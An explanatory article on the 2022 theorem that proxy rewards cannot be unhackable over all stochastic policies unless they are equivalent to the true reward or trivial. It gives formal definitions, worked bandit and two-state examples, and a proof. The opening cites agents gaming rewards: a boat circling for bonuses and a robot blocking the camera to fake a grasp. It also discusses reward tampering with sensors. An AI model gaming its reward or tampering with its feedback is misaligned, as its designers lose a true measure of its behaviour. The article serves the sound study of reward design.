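# Why no useful proxy reward is unhackable over all stochastic policies

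## What exactly does the theorem say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Designers write a formula for the rewards or train a second program to estimate them from human judgements. These rewards usually stand in for a goal that nobody has fully specified. Reward hacking happens when the agent collects more of the stand-in reward while doing worse at the goal. In 2016, for example, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles picking up bonus items instead of following the track. In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned reward function scored this as a success. The tendency of a measure to stop tracking its intended target once people optimise it is known outside machine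 learning as Goodhart's law.

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the agent optimises in its place. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and asked which proxies are unhackable. They showed that if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all behaviour equally.

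### Environments, policies and visit counts

The theorem concerns finite Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. Such a process has a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a finite set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each state after a given action in a given state, and a starting distribution gives the chance of beginning in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ. Everything except the reward function is called the environment. Comparing a proxy with a true reward means changing the reward function while keeping the environment fixed.

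A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1, and stochastic in general. It is stationary if the probabilities depend only on the current state, so the agent cannot use memory of earlier steps. The value of a policy, J(π), is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent follows it.

One more quantity carries most of the mathematics. The visit count F(π)[s, a] is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s:

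F(π)[s, a] = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The visit counts of a policy form a table of the same shape as the reward table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. To get from there to the value, start with the expected reward at step t, which is the sum over all pairs (s, a) of the chance of that pair at step t times R(s, a). Multiply by γᵗ and add up over all steps. Then change the order of the two sums, so that the sum over steps comes first for each pair (s, a). That inner sum is the visit count, and the result is

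J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ F(π)[s, a] · R(s, a) = F(π)·R.

A policy's value is therefore the dot product of its table of discounted visit counts and the reward table, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose there is a single state with two actions, γ is 0.9, and the policy picks the left action with probability 0.7. The discounted number of steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the visit counts are 7 for left and 3 for right. If the reward is 2 for left and 1 for right, the value is 7·2 + 3·1 = 17. Under a proxy reward of 1 for left and 4 for right, the same policy has value 7·1 + 3·4 = 19. The policy and the environment affect the value only through the visit counts, which don't depend on the reward.

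### When two rewards are hackable

Write R₁ and J₁ for the true reward and the values it gives, and R₂ and J₂ for the proxy. Skalse and colleagues define the two rewards as hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A reversal is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in strictly opposite orders. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a reversal, and unhackable otherwise. This depends on the environment as well as the set of policies, so the same two reward functions can be hackable in one setting and unhackable in another.

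A pair of rewards can be unhackable for two uninteresting reasons: the rewards are equivalent, or one of them is trivial. Two rewards are equivalent on a set of policies if they order the policies in the same way, that is, if J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′). A reward is trivial on the set if it gives every policy in it the same value. Equivalent rewards contain no reversal, and neither does a pair with a trivial reward, because a reversal needs a strict difference under both rewards.

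Imagine for a moment that an agent has only three policies to choose from, A, B and C. The table shows the possibilities.

| Reward | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Relation to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Stretched proxy | 30 | 2 | −5 | Equivalent |
| Flat proxy | 4 | 4 | 4 | Trivial, so unhackable |
| Scrambled proxy | 5 | 1 | 2 | Hackable: B and C change places |
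| Coarse proxy | 5 | 5 | 1 | Unhackable, yet neither trivial nor equivalent |

The coarse proxy doesn't distinguish A from B, but it never ranks a worse policy strictly above a better one. It would be useful to a designer who could specify only rough distinctions. The theorem addresses whether proxies of this kind remain unhackable when the agent can choose any stochastic policy.

The definition of unhackability has to allow ties like the one between A and B. If every strict difference in the true reward had to appear in the proxy, and vice versa, "unhackable" would mean the same as "equivalent" and there would be nothing to prove. Earlier work, going back to Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999, had treated two reward functions as interchangeable when they order policies identically. Unhackability loosens that standard by allowing two policies to tie under one reward function and differ under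 the other, and Skalse and colleagues offer it as a notion of being "aligned enough". This guarantee is weaker, since it permits a move from A to B that lowers the true reward and leaves the coarse proxy unchanged. The definition does rule out any move that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The definition is also symmetric, so exchanging the labels "true" and "proxy" leaves the set of reversals unchanged. People worry mainly about the proxy rising while the true reward falls, and every reversal includes such a move. In the formula above, going from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and going from π to π′ does the opposite. Requiring the proxy to rise throughout training would therefore change nothing, because the two-step course from π′ to π already meets that condition.

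Unhackability is symmetric but not transitive. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to every other reward, so if unhackability were transitive, any two rewards would be unhackable with respect to each other. A designer therefore cannot show that a proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward by showing that each is unhackable with respect to some third reward.

Skalse and colleagues define unhackability over all pairs of policies, rather than only asking how the policy that maximises the proxy fares under the true reward, because training often stops well short of the optimum. By "optimising" they mean any search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher proxy reward. One example is stochastic gradient descent, which trains most neural networks by making small corrections. They assume nothing about the path the search takes through the space of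 policies. They concede that this is conservative, but argue that it is justified because optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are erratic. They give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. In 2021, researchers who tuned its training procedure more carefully found that the robot had begun to cartwheel, and it outscored earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. Nobody had planned for this behaviour, so a guarantee that covered only the expected gaits would have been of little use.

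The definition also covers reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the sensors or memory that produce its reward, if the description of the state includes the condition of those sensors. Some writers separate tampering from reward hacking, but under this definition it is one more kind of behaviour with a high proxy value and a low true value.

### The statement

The theorem concerns the set of all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, in any environment of the kind described above.

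**Theorem.** If two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies, and neither is trivial on that set, then they are equivalent on it.

Skalse and colleagues derive this result as a corollary. Their main theorem has the same conclusion for any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a set where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all stationary policies contains an open set, for example the policies close to the one that picks every action with equal probability.

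The converse needs no proof, since equivalent rewards and trivial rewards never produce a reversal. Two rewards are therefore unhackable over all stationary policies if and only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. In other words, every pair of non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent produces a reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states the theorem in this second form. It also extends the definition to errors in an agent's model of its environment, and proves the 2022 theorem in a different way, by comparing the slopes of the two value functions at each policy.

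The theorem allows three cases. If the true reward is trivial, nothing the agent does matters, so any proxy is safe. If the proxy is trivial, it is safe because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one behaviour to another, but this also makes it useless for training. If the two rewards are equivalent, the proxy is useful, but it must order every pair of stochastic policies correctly, ties included, so writing it in effect means specifying the entire true policy ordering. The coarse proxy in the three-policy table was informative and safe despite being incomplete, but no such proxy exists over all stochastic policies.

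The theorem holds for every environment of the stated kind and every pair of rewards, but it only guarantees that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies. It does not establish how much true reward is at stake, or how likely a learning algorithm is to reach the policies concerned. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing two rewards are hackable is not enough to tell whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. This is why some critics call the definition too strict, and Skalse and colleagues partly agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, uses a less demanding alternative.

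### The wording of the abstract

Many readers will know the result from a sentence in the abstract: when every stochastic policy is available, two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". Taken literally, this claim is false in two ways.

The more serious fault in the abstract's wording is that it omits the case where the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they order policies the same way. If R is any non-constant reward and the proxy is 2R, every policy's value under the proxy is twice its value under R. The ordering is unchanged, so no reversal can exist, even though neither reward is constant. The abstract's wording even implies that a non-constant reward is hackable with respect to itself.

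The other fault is the word "constant", which should be "trivial". A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. Constant rewards, which assign the same number to every state and action, are trivial, but so are some rewards with unequal values, because a gain at one step cancels a loss at another whatever the agent does. These non-constant rewards are also unhackable with respect to every reward.

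The formal statements in the body of the paper are correct on both points, and the authors had set the equivalent case aside as uninteresting before they stated their results. Still, the omission matters to anyone who takes the abstract as the theorem. If the abstract's version were true, even a perfect specification of the goal would be hackable, and reward design would be hopeless by definition. The actual theorem allows a perfect specification to be unhackable, but nothing short of one.

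### Provenance and assumptions

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* is by Joar Skalse of Oxford, Nikolaus Howe of Mila and the Université de Montréal, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger of Cambridge. They posted it on arXiv and presented it at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. The conference proceedings list it under that title, but the PDF linked there is headed "Reward Hacking". "Gaming" comes from an earlier version presented at ICML, another machine-learning conference, which used "ungameable" for "unhackable". One figure in the NeurIPS paper still has the label "gameable". Both sets of terms refer to the same definition.

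The assumptions, which the conference version sets out in a single sentence, are mild.

- **Finitely many states and actions.** This makes the visit counts a finite table. Robots with continuous joint angles fall outside the theorem as stated, and the authors leave such environments to future work.
- **At least two actions.** With one action there would be one policy, and every reward would be trivial.
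- **Every state is reachable.** Little hangs on this one. A state that no policy ever reaches contributes nothing to any value, so one can delete it from the description without changing any comparison.
- **Rewards that depend only on the current state and action.** A reward that also depends on the next state fits after a small repair: replace it with its average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The average has to be finite. No policy's value changes, because values are expectations in the first place. Rewards that depend on the agent's whole history do not fit.

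The range of the discount factor also needs a small correction. Skalse and colleagues allow γ to equal 1, but their proof uses the fact that the visit counts of every policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite at γ = 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates the theorem with γ strictly below 1, and that version is the safe one to use.

The theorem puts no condition on the transition probabilities. The environment may be random or deterministic, and it may have few states or many. The proxy doesn't have to be a bad one either. Even a proxy whose table differs from the true reward by a millionth in a single entry is hackable, if that difference changes the policy ordering and neither reward is trivial.

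### Why the result is not obvious

Two different ways of scoring things need not clash, so the theorem is not a truism. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), two functions familiar from neural networks, are a counterexample. ReLU sends a number x to the larger of x and 0, so it is zero for negative numbers and rises in a straight line after that. Tanh rises smoothly everywhere, from −1 to 1.

If we use tanh and ReLU to score numbers, they never put two numbers in strictly opposite orders. If tanh(x) is smaller than tanh(y), then x is smaller than y, because tanh always rises. ReLU(x) is then at most ReLU(y), because ReLU never falls. Neither function is constant, and they are not equivalent, because ReLU gives −2 and −1 the same score of 0, while tanh gives them about −0.96 and −0.76.

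ReLU is a coarse proxy for tanh. It gives every number at or below zero the same score and otherwise orders numbers as tanh does. A reward designer would like a similar proxy for policies, such as one that scores all bad behaviour equally and ranks acceptable behaviour correctly. Such proxies can exist when two functions score an arbitrary set of options, so the obstacle must come from something particular to rewards and policies.

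The theorem relies partly on the identity J(π) = F(π)·R, which makes a policy's value J(π) a linear function of its visit counts F(π). ReLU is flat below zero and rises above it, so the same change in input can alter its output in one place and not in another. With a linear function, a change that has no effect from one starting point has no effect from any. So if a change in visit counts doesn't affect a proxy's value among bad policies, the same change can't affect it among good ones.

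However, linearity alone does not prove the theorem, because the three-policy table is compatible with it. Suppose an agent has one state and three actions, and policies A, B and C each always take a different action. Suitable rewards then reproduce every row of the table, including the coarse proxy's. That proxy is unhackable if the agent must commit to a single action, but not if it can mix them.

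## What does a reversal look like in a small environment?

### Three actions and one state

An agent chooses once among three actions, a, b and c, a set-up known as a three-armed bandit. The rewards are as follows.

| Reward | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true reward ranks a above b and b above c, while the proxy ranks a first and ties b and c. Like the coarse proxy in the three-policy table, this proxy is unhackable as long as the agent must commit to a single action.

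Suppose the agent can randomise, and it moves from "always b" to a policy that picks a with probability 0.4 and c with probability 0.6. The proxy value rises from 0 to 0.4, but the true value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is a reversal. Repeating the choice forever with a discount factor γ would multiply all these values by 1/(1 − γ), so the reversal would remain.

The reversal happens because the proxy gives b and c the same reward. Swapping b for a gamble between a and c therefore never lowers the expected proxy reward, however small the chance of getting a. The true reward for b is 0.5, so the swap lowers the expected true reward whenever the gamble's expected true reward is below 0.5.

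A policy forms a reversal with "always b" exactly when it sometimes picks a and picks c more often than a. To see why, let x, y and z be the probabilities of a, b and c. The policy's proxy value is x, which beats the 0 of "always b" whenever x is positive. Its true value is x + 0.5y, which is below the 0.5 of "always b" when 2x + y is less than 1. Since x + y + z = 1, that is the same as x being less than z. Even a tiny change from "always b" can produce a reversal. With 1% a, 97% b and 2% c, the proxy value rises to 0.01 and the true value falls to 0.495.

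Breaking the tie doesn't solve the problem. If b gets a proxy reward of 0.3, the proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but the same gamble is still better than b under the proxy (0.4 against 0.3) and worse under the true reward (0.4 against 0.5). If b gets 0.7 instead, a gamble with a 0.6 chance of a is worse than b under the proxy and better under the true reward. With a and c fixed at 1 and 0, only a proxy reward of exactly 0.5 for b leaves no gamble that the proxy and the true reward rank differently against b. The order of the three rewards is enough to rank the deterministic policies correctly, but ranking the gambles correctly also requires the right relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

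### Two states, four deterministic policies

With one state, the agent's actions can't affect its later options. Skalse and colleagues also study an environment where they can, with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. Action 0 always leads to state 0, and action 1 to state 1. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

The subscripts of the four deterministic policies give their actions in state 0 and state 1, in that order, so π₀₁ takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. This policy stays wherever it starts, π₁₀ alternates between the states, π₀₀ goes to state 0 and remains there, and π₁₁ does the same with state 1.

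Skalse and colleagues consider the ordering π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁, π₁₀, from worst to best, and give a proxy that ties the first two and keeps the rest of the order. They don't specify a true reward table, but the one below produces that ordering.

| State | True reward, action 0 | True reward, action 1 | Proxy reward, action 0 | Proxy reward, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

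The tables differ in one entry: the proxy pays 2 for leaving state 1, where the true reward pays 1.

The values follow from the discounted visit counts, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 for every policy. If π₀₀ starts in state 0, it spends all 2 discounted steps there. If it starts in state 1, it spends the first step there, which counts as 1, and the remaining 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 in state 0. Averaging over the two starts gives 1.5 visits to state 0 and 0.5 to state 1, all with action 0. By the same reasoning, π₁₁ has 0.5 visits to state 0 and 1.5 to state 1, all with action 1. The other two policies treat the states symmetrically, so they visit each state once on average.

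| Policy | Visits to (0, 0) | Visits to (0, 1) | Visits to (1, 0) | Visits to (1, 1) | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| π₀₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π₁₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| π₁₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

In the column headings, (s, a) means taking action a in state s. The dot product for π₁₀ is 3 + 1 = 4 with the true reward and 3 + 2 = 5 with the proxy.

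Both value columns rise or stay level from top to bottom, so there is no reversal among the deterministic policies. The proxy values tie at the top because an agent in state 1 can either stay there forever and collect 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, or leave, collect 2 at once, and get nothing more if it then stays in state 0. Under the true reward, leaving gives only 1, so staying is better.

### The value of every stochastic policy

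Let p be the probability of taking action 1 in state 0, and q the probability of taking it in state 1. Each stationary policy is then a point (p, q) in a square, with the four deterministic policies at the corners. For example, π₀₁ is the point (0, 1).

Write d₀ and d₁ for the discounted visits to the two states. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state the standard conservation rule for such counts. The visits to a state equal the probability of starting there, plus γ times the visits that lead into it. Here an agent enters state 1 by taking action 1 in either state, so

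d₁ = 0.5 + 0.5(p·d₀ + q·d₁).

The total is 2, so d₀ = 2 − d₁. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

d₁ = (1 + 2p)/(2 + p − q) and d₀ = (3 − 2q)/(2 + p − q).

Action 1 in state 0 pays 3 under both rewards, which contributes 3p·d₀. In state 1 the true reward pays 1 whatever the agent does. The proxy pays 2 with probability 1 − q and 1 with probability q, or 2 − q on average. Therefore

true value = 3p·d₀ + d₁ = (1 + 11p − 6pq)/(2 + p − q),

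proxy value = 3p·d₀ + (2 − q)·d₁ = (2 − q + 13p − 8pq)/(2 + p − q).

Setting p and q to 0 or 1 gives the eight values in the table. Both formulas are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that values have this form in every finite environment with γ below 1.

### Finding the reversal

At π₀₁, the proxy value and the true value are both 1. The policy (0.05, 0) always leaves state 1 but leaves state 0 only one time in twenty. Moving from π₀₁ to this policy raises the proxy value to 2.65/2.05, or about 1.29, and lowers the true value to 1.55/2.05, or about 0.76.

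Setting q to 0 turns π₀₁ into π₀₀, which leaves the proxy value at 1 and halves the true value. Raising p to 0.05 then adds a few transitions from state 0 to state 1, each with a reward of 3 under both reward functions. These transitions raise the proxy value above 1 but only partly make up for the loss in true value.

| Policy (p, q) | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), which is π₀₁ | 1 | 1 |
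| (0, 0), which is π₀₀ | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.05, 0) | 1.29 | 0.76 |
| (0.1, 0) | 1.57 | 1 |
| (1, 0), which is π₁₀ | 5 | 4 |

When q = 0, the true value is (1 + 11p)/(2 + p), which rises back to 1 at p = 0.1. Every p strictly between 0 and 0.1 therefore gives a reversal with π₀₁.

This is the three-action example again, with π₁₀, π₀₁ and π₀₀ in the roles of a, b and c. The match is exact for visit counts rather than action probabilities. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the visit counts of all policies form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' visit counts, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In this environment the hull is a quadrilateral. The policies with q = 0 lie on the edge between π₀₀ and π₁₀, and the visit counts of (0.05, 0) are a weighted average of about 92.7% those of π₀₀ and 7.3% those of π₁₀. The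 share is 7.3% rather than 5% because an agent that stays in state 0 faces the same choice again at the next step. The true value is then 0.5 + 0.073 × 3.5, or about 0.76, as before.

Neither a large jump nor a deterministic starting point is necessary. Moving from π₀₁ to (0.01, 0.9) already raises the proxy to about 1.04 and lowers the true value to about 0.95. For a reversal in the middle of the square, take the policy that flips a fair coin in both states. It has a true value of 2.5 and a proxy value of 3. The slopes of the two formulas at that point are:

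| Slope at (0.5, 0.5) | As p increases | As q increases |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| Proxy value | 3 | −1 |

Lowering q raises the value under both rewards, but four times as much under the proxy, which gives too much reward for leaving state 1. Lowering p reduces both values by similar amounts. A step that lowers q by six times as much as p therefore raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. For example, moving to (0.45, 0.2) raises the proxy value from 3 to 3.08 and lowers the true value from 2.5 to about 2.40. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same test in general. If some direction raises one value and lowers the other, a short enough step along it produces a reversal. One example can't show why such a pair of policies must exist for any two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent.

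### Full optimisation can still be harmless

In this environment π₁₀ is the best policy under both rewards. Checking the four corners is enough to show this because, as Karwowski and colleagues recall, every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy. The two rewards are still hackable, even though a designer who trained on the proxy and reached its optimum would get a true value of 4, the highest possible.

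If training starts at π₀₁, passes through (0.05, 0) and ends at π₁₀, the proxy value goes from 1 to 1.29 to 5, while the true value goes from 1 to 0.76 to 4. Stopping at the middle policy would leave the designer worse off than before training began. The formulas don't imply that a real learning algorithm would take this route. On a more direct route, where the visit counts move in a straight line from those of π₀₁ to those of π₁₀, both values would rise throughout.

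With other proxies, the true reward falls towards the end of training. Karwowski and colleagues give an example, also with two states and two actions, in which they train policies with gradually increasing optimisation pressure. At zero pressure the policy is uniformly random, and at full pressure it is optimal for the proxy. With one of their proxies, the true reward rises and then falls as the pressure increases. When the policies are plotted by their visit counts, their path reaches an edge of the four-cornered figure, turns along it, and ends at a corner where the true reward is lower than at some earlier points on the path.

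### The same effect in a corridor

Skalse and colleagues introduce their theorem with a picture of a corridor in which an agent can step left, step right or stay still. The reward depends only on the agent's position. The true reward is a Gaussian (a bell curve), and the proxy is a step function that is high across the middle and low outside it. The proxy looks like a sensible approximation of the true reward.

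An agent stands at point B, between A and C. One policy stays at B, and the other travels to A or C with equal probability. The second policy is better under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

The paper gives no numbers for this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the true reward at position x is e^(−x²/2), and the proxy is 1 from −2 to 2 and 0 elsewhere. A is at −3, B is at −2 and C is at −1, and the agent stays at A or C once it arrives.

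| Reward per step | A | B | C | Average of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Proxy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the agent could only pick a position and stay there, the step function would never rank two positions in the wrong order. It ties some of them, but a position with a higher proxy reward is always closer to the centre and so has a higher true reward. Allowing the gamble creates a reversal, because switching from it to staying at B raises the proxy reward from 0.5 to 1 per step after the first but lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.14.

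The step function gives the two better positions, B and C, the same reward. The agent gains nothing under the proxy by reaching C instead of B, so it has reason to turn down a risk worth taking. This is the opposite of the error in the three-action example, where the agent had reason to take bad risks because the proxy gave the two worse options the same reward, and ending up with the worst one didn't lower its score.

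## Why does randomising between two policies force the result?

The reversals in the three-action example and the corridor came from comparing a sure option with a gamble between something better and something worse. The same comparison proves the theorem in general. Two unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy. Under each reward, every other policy has the same value as some gamble between the best and the worst. If a policy matches different gambles under the two rewards, any gamble with odds in between is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which is a reversal.

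Skalse and colleagues give this argument before their main theorem, for agents with memory. Such an agent follows a history-dependent policy, whose action probabilities may depend on every state and action so far. The theorem is about stationary policies, and one more fact about visit counts extends the argument to them.

### Tossing a coin before the first step

Take two policies, π⁺ and π⁻, and a weight λ between 0 and 1. Before the first step the agent draws π⁺ with probability λ and π⁻ otherwise, and it then follows the policy it drew forever. Call this the mixture M(λ). Its value is an expectation over the draw, so for any reward function

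J(M(λ)) = λ·J(π⁺) + (1 − λ)·J(π⁻).

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value moves in a straight line from J(π⁻) to J(π⁺).

A history-dependent policy can produce every history with the same probability as the mixture does, without storing the result of the private coin toss, because the history contains all the relevant evidence about which policy was drawn. After any history, the policy averages the action probabilities of π⁺ and π⁻, weighting each by the probability that the agent drew it, given the actions taken so far. If the agent has ever taken an action that π⁻ never takes, for instance, the weight on π⁺ is 1 from then on.

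Mixing in a little of a better policy is a common step in proofs about reinforcement learning. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for an agent that must keep some cost within a limit, when every highest-reward policy exceeds that limit. If a permitted policy's cost were below the limit, mixing in a small share of a highest-reward policy would raise the reward without exceeding the limit. So the best permitted policy's cost always equals the limit.

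### A shared best policy and a shared worst policy

Suppose that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable. Among the policies with the highest value under R₁, let π⁺ be one with the highest value under R₂. Then π⁺ is best under both rewards. If some policy π had a higher value than π⁺ under R₂, it could not be among the best policies for R₁, because π⁺ has the highest R₂ value of those. So π would have a lower value than π⁺ under R₁ and a higher one under R₂, which is a reversal.

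A shared worst policy π⁻ exists for the same reason. Among the policies with the lowest value under R₁, π⁻ can be any with the lowest value under R₂. Any policy with a lower value than π⁻ under R₂ would have a higher value under R₁, so the two would form a reversal.

The choice has to be made in two stages because policies can tie on proxy value. In the three-action example, "always b" and "always c" both have the lowest possible proxy value, but only "always c" is also worst under the true reward.

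Both choices require policies that reach the highest and lowest values. These policies exist because the visit counts that policies can produce form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set has a maximum and a minimum. The visit counts of the policies that tie for best under R₁ also form a closed and bounded set, so the second stage works too.

Two rewards with no best policy in common are therefore always hackable. Rewards that share a best policy can also be hackable. In the two-state environment, π₁₀ is best under both rewards and π₀₀ is worst under both, but the rewards rank many pairs of policies in between in opposite orders.

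### Giving every policy a position on the scale

Now assume that neither reward is trivial. Then π⁺ has a strictly higher value than π⁻ under each of them, and the value of M(λ) rises strictly with λ under each. The value of any policy π lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest, so exactly one weight α gives a mixture with the same R₁ value as π, and exactly one weight β gives a mixture with the same R₂ value:

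α = (J₁(π) − J₁(π⁻)) / (J₁(π⁺) − J₁(π⁻)),

β = (J₂(π) − J₂(π⁻)) / (J₂(π⁺) − J₂(π⁻)).

Suppose α is smaller than β, and let δ = (α + β)/2 be the weight halfway between them. The mixture M(δ) has a higher value than π under R₁ because δ is above α, but a lower value than π under R₂ because δ is below β, so the pair forms a reversal. If α is larger than β, the same mixture forms a reversal in the other direction. Neither reversal can occur if the rewards are unhackable, so α = β for every policy.

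Setting the two fractions equal and solving for J₂(π) gives

J₂(π) = c·J₁(π) + k, where c = (J₂(π⁺) − J₂(π⁻)) / (J₁(π⁺) − J₁(π⁻)) and k = J₂(π⁻) − c·J₁(π⁻).

The numbers c and k are the same for every policy, and c is positive, so the two rewards order all policies identically, as the theorem claims. The formula also shows that the gaps between policies' values must be in proportion under the two rewards, which identical ordering alone does not guarantee. This is why action b had only one safe proxy reward in the three-action example. The proxy gave actions a and c the same rewards as the true reward did, which forces the constants to be c = 1 and k = 0, so b must get exactly 0.5.

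The argument requires non-trivial rewards so that the denominators are not zero. If R₂ is trivial, the denominator of β is zero and every mixture has the same R₂ value as π, so there is no particular weight β to compare with α.

### The proof as a way of finding reversals

The proof also gives a method for finding a reversal. It starts with a policy that both rewards rank best and one that both rank worst, then computes α and β for some other policy. If α and β differ, mixing the best and worst policies with the weight halfway between α and β gives a policy that forms a reversal with the other one. If the rewards share no best or worst policy, searching for one already produces a reversal.

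In the two-state environment, values run from 0.5 to 4 under the true reward R₁ and from 1 to 5 under the proxy R₂. The recipe gives the following.

| Policy | α | β | Halfway weight δ | True value: policy, mixture | Proxy value: policy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₁ | 0.14 | 0 | 0.07 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 1.29 |
| π₁₁ | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 3, 2.63 | 3, 3.43 |
| Fair coin in both states | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 2.5, 2.38 | 3, 3.14 |

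Each mixture draws π₁₀ with probability δ and π₀₀ otherwise. In every row, switching to the mixture raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

### Two ways to mix left and right

These mixtures use memory, or a coin toss that the agent remembers, and the theorem is about stationary policies, which have neither. Skalse and colleagues therefore say the argument doesn't apply to stationary policies. They add that averaging the action probabilities of two stationary policies does give a stationary policy, but has a different effect from mixing the policies.

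The paper's example is a hallway where the agent can move left or right. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction once and sticking to it, whereas averaging their action probabilities means picking a new direction at every step. If the hallway is long, the agent starts in the middle, and both directions are equally likely, the mixture always takes the agent ten cells from the start after ten steps. With a fresh choice at each step, the agent gets that far with probability 1/512, and its most likely position is the cell it started from.

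However, the hallway also shows that an agent can sometimes do without memory. If it always starts in the same cell, it can toss a coin there to choose a direction, then go left in every cell to the left of the start and right in every cell to the right. This policy is stationary and behaves exactly like the mixture, because the agent's position shows which way the coin landed. This fails when the starting cell varies, since the agent may pass through the same cell going left from one start and going right from another.

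### Averaging visit counts instead

What the proof needs is less than a stationary policy that behaves like the mixture. It needs one with the same value under both rewards, and since value depends only on visit counts, a stationary policy with the same visit counts is enough. Proposition 1 of Karwowski and colleagues implies that such a policy always exists. This is the convex-hull result from the two-state example, and a convex hull contains the straight line between any two of its points. The visit counts of M(λ) are the weighted average λF(π⁺) + (1 − λ)F(π⁻), which lies on the line between two points of the hull. Some stationary policy σ(λ) therefore has exactly those visit counts, and for each reward

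J(σ(λ)) = λ·J(π⁺) + (1 − λ)·J(π⁻).

The proof still works if π⁺ and π⁻ are stationary policies and σ(λ) replaces M(λ) throughout, so the theorem holds for the set of all stationary policies. Skalse and colleagues are right that the mixture is usually not stationary, but this is a smaller obstacle for the full set than their wording suggests. Their longer proof also covers many smaller sets.

The part of the proposition that matters here has a short proof of its own. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the transition probabilities and I(s′) for the probability of starting in s′. By the conservation rule used in the two-state example, the visit counts f of any policy satisfy

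Σₐ f(s′, a) = I(s′) + γ·Σₛ,ₐ f(s, a)·P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′.

If two tables of non-negative numbers satisfy these equations, so does any weighted average of them, because both sides are linear in f and the starting term stays the same when the weights add up to 1. It remains to show that every such table comes from a stationary policy. Define one by dividing each entry by the total for its state:

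π(a | s) = f(s, a) / Σ_b f(s, b).

In a state whose total is zero, π can use any action probabilities. With the action probabilities fixed, the conservation rule becomes a set of equations for the state totals alone. Both the totals in the table and the true discounted visits of π satisfy these equations. There is only one solution, because the difference between any two solutions must be no larger than γ times its own size, and γ is below 1. So the totals agree, and so do the separate entries.

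Karwowski and colleagues, who take these facts from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook, print the formula for π with an extra factor of 1 − γ, which would make the action probabilities add up to 1 − γ instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues give the correct formula.

The conservation rule holds whether or not the agent has a memory, so the visit counts of history-dependent policies satisfy it too. Every history-dependent policy therefore has the same visit counts as some stationary policy. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, note that textbooks have reported this equivalence for decades. As a result, two rewards have a reversal among history-dependent policies exactly when they have one among stationary policies.

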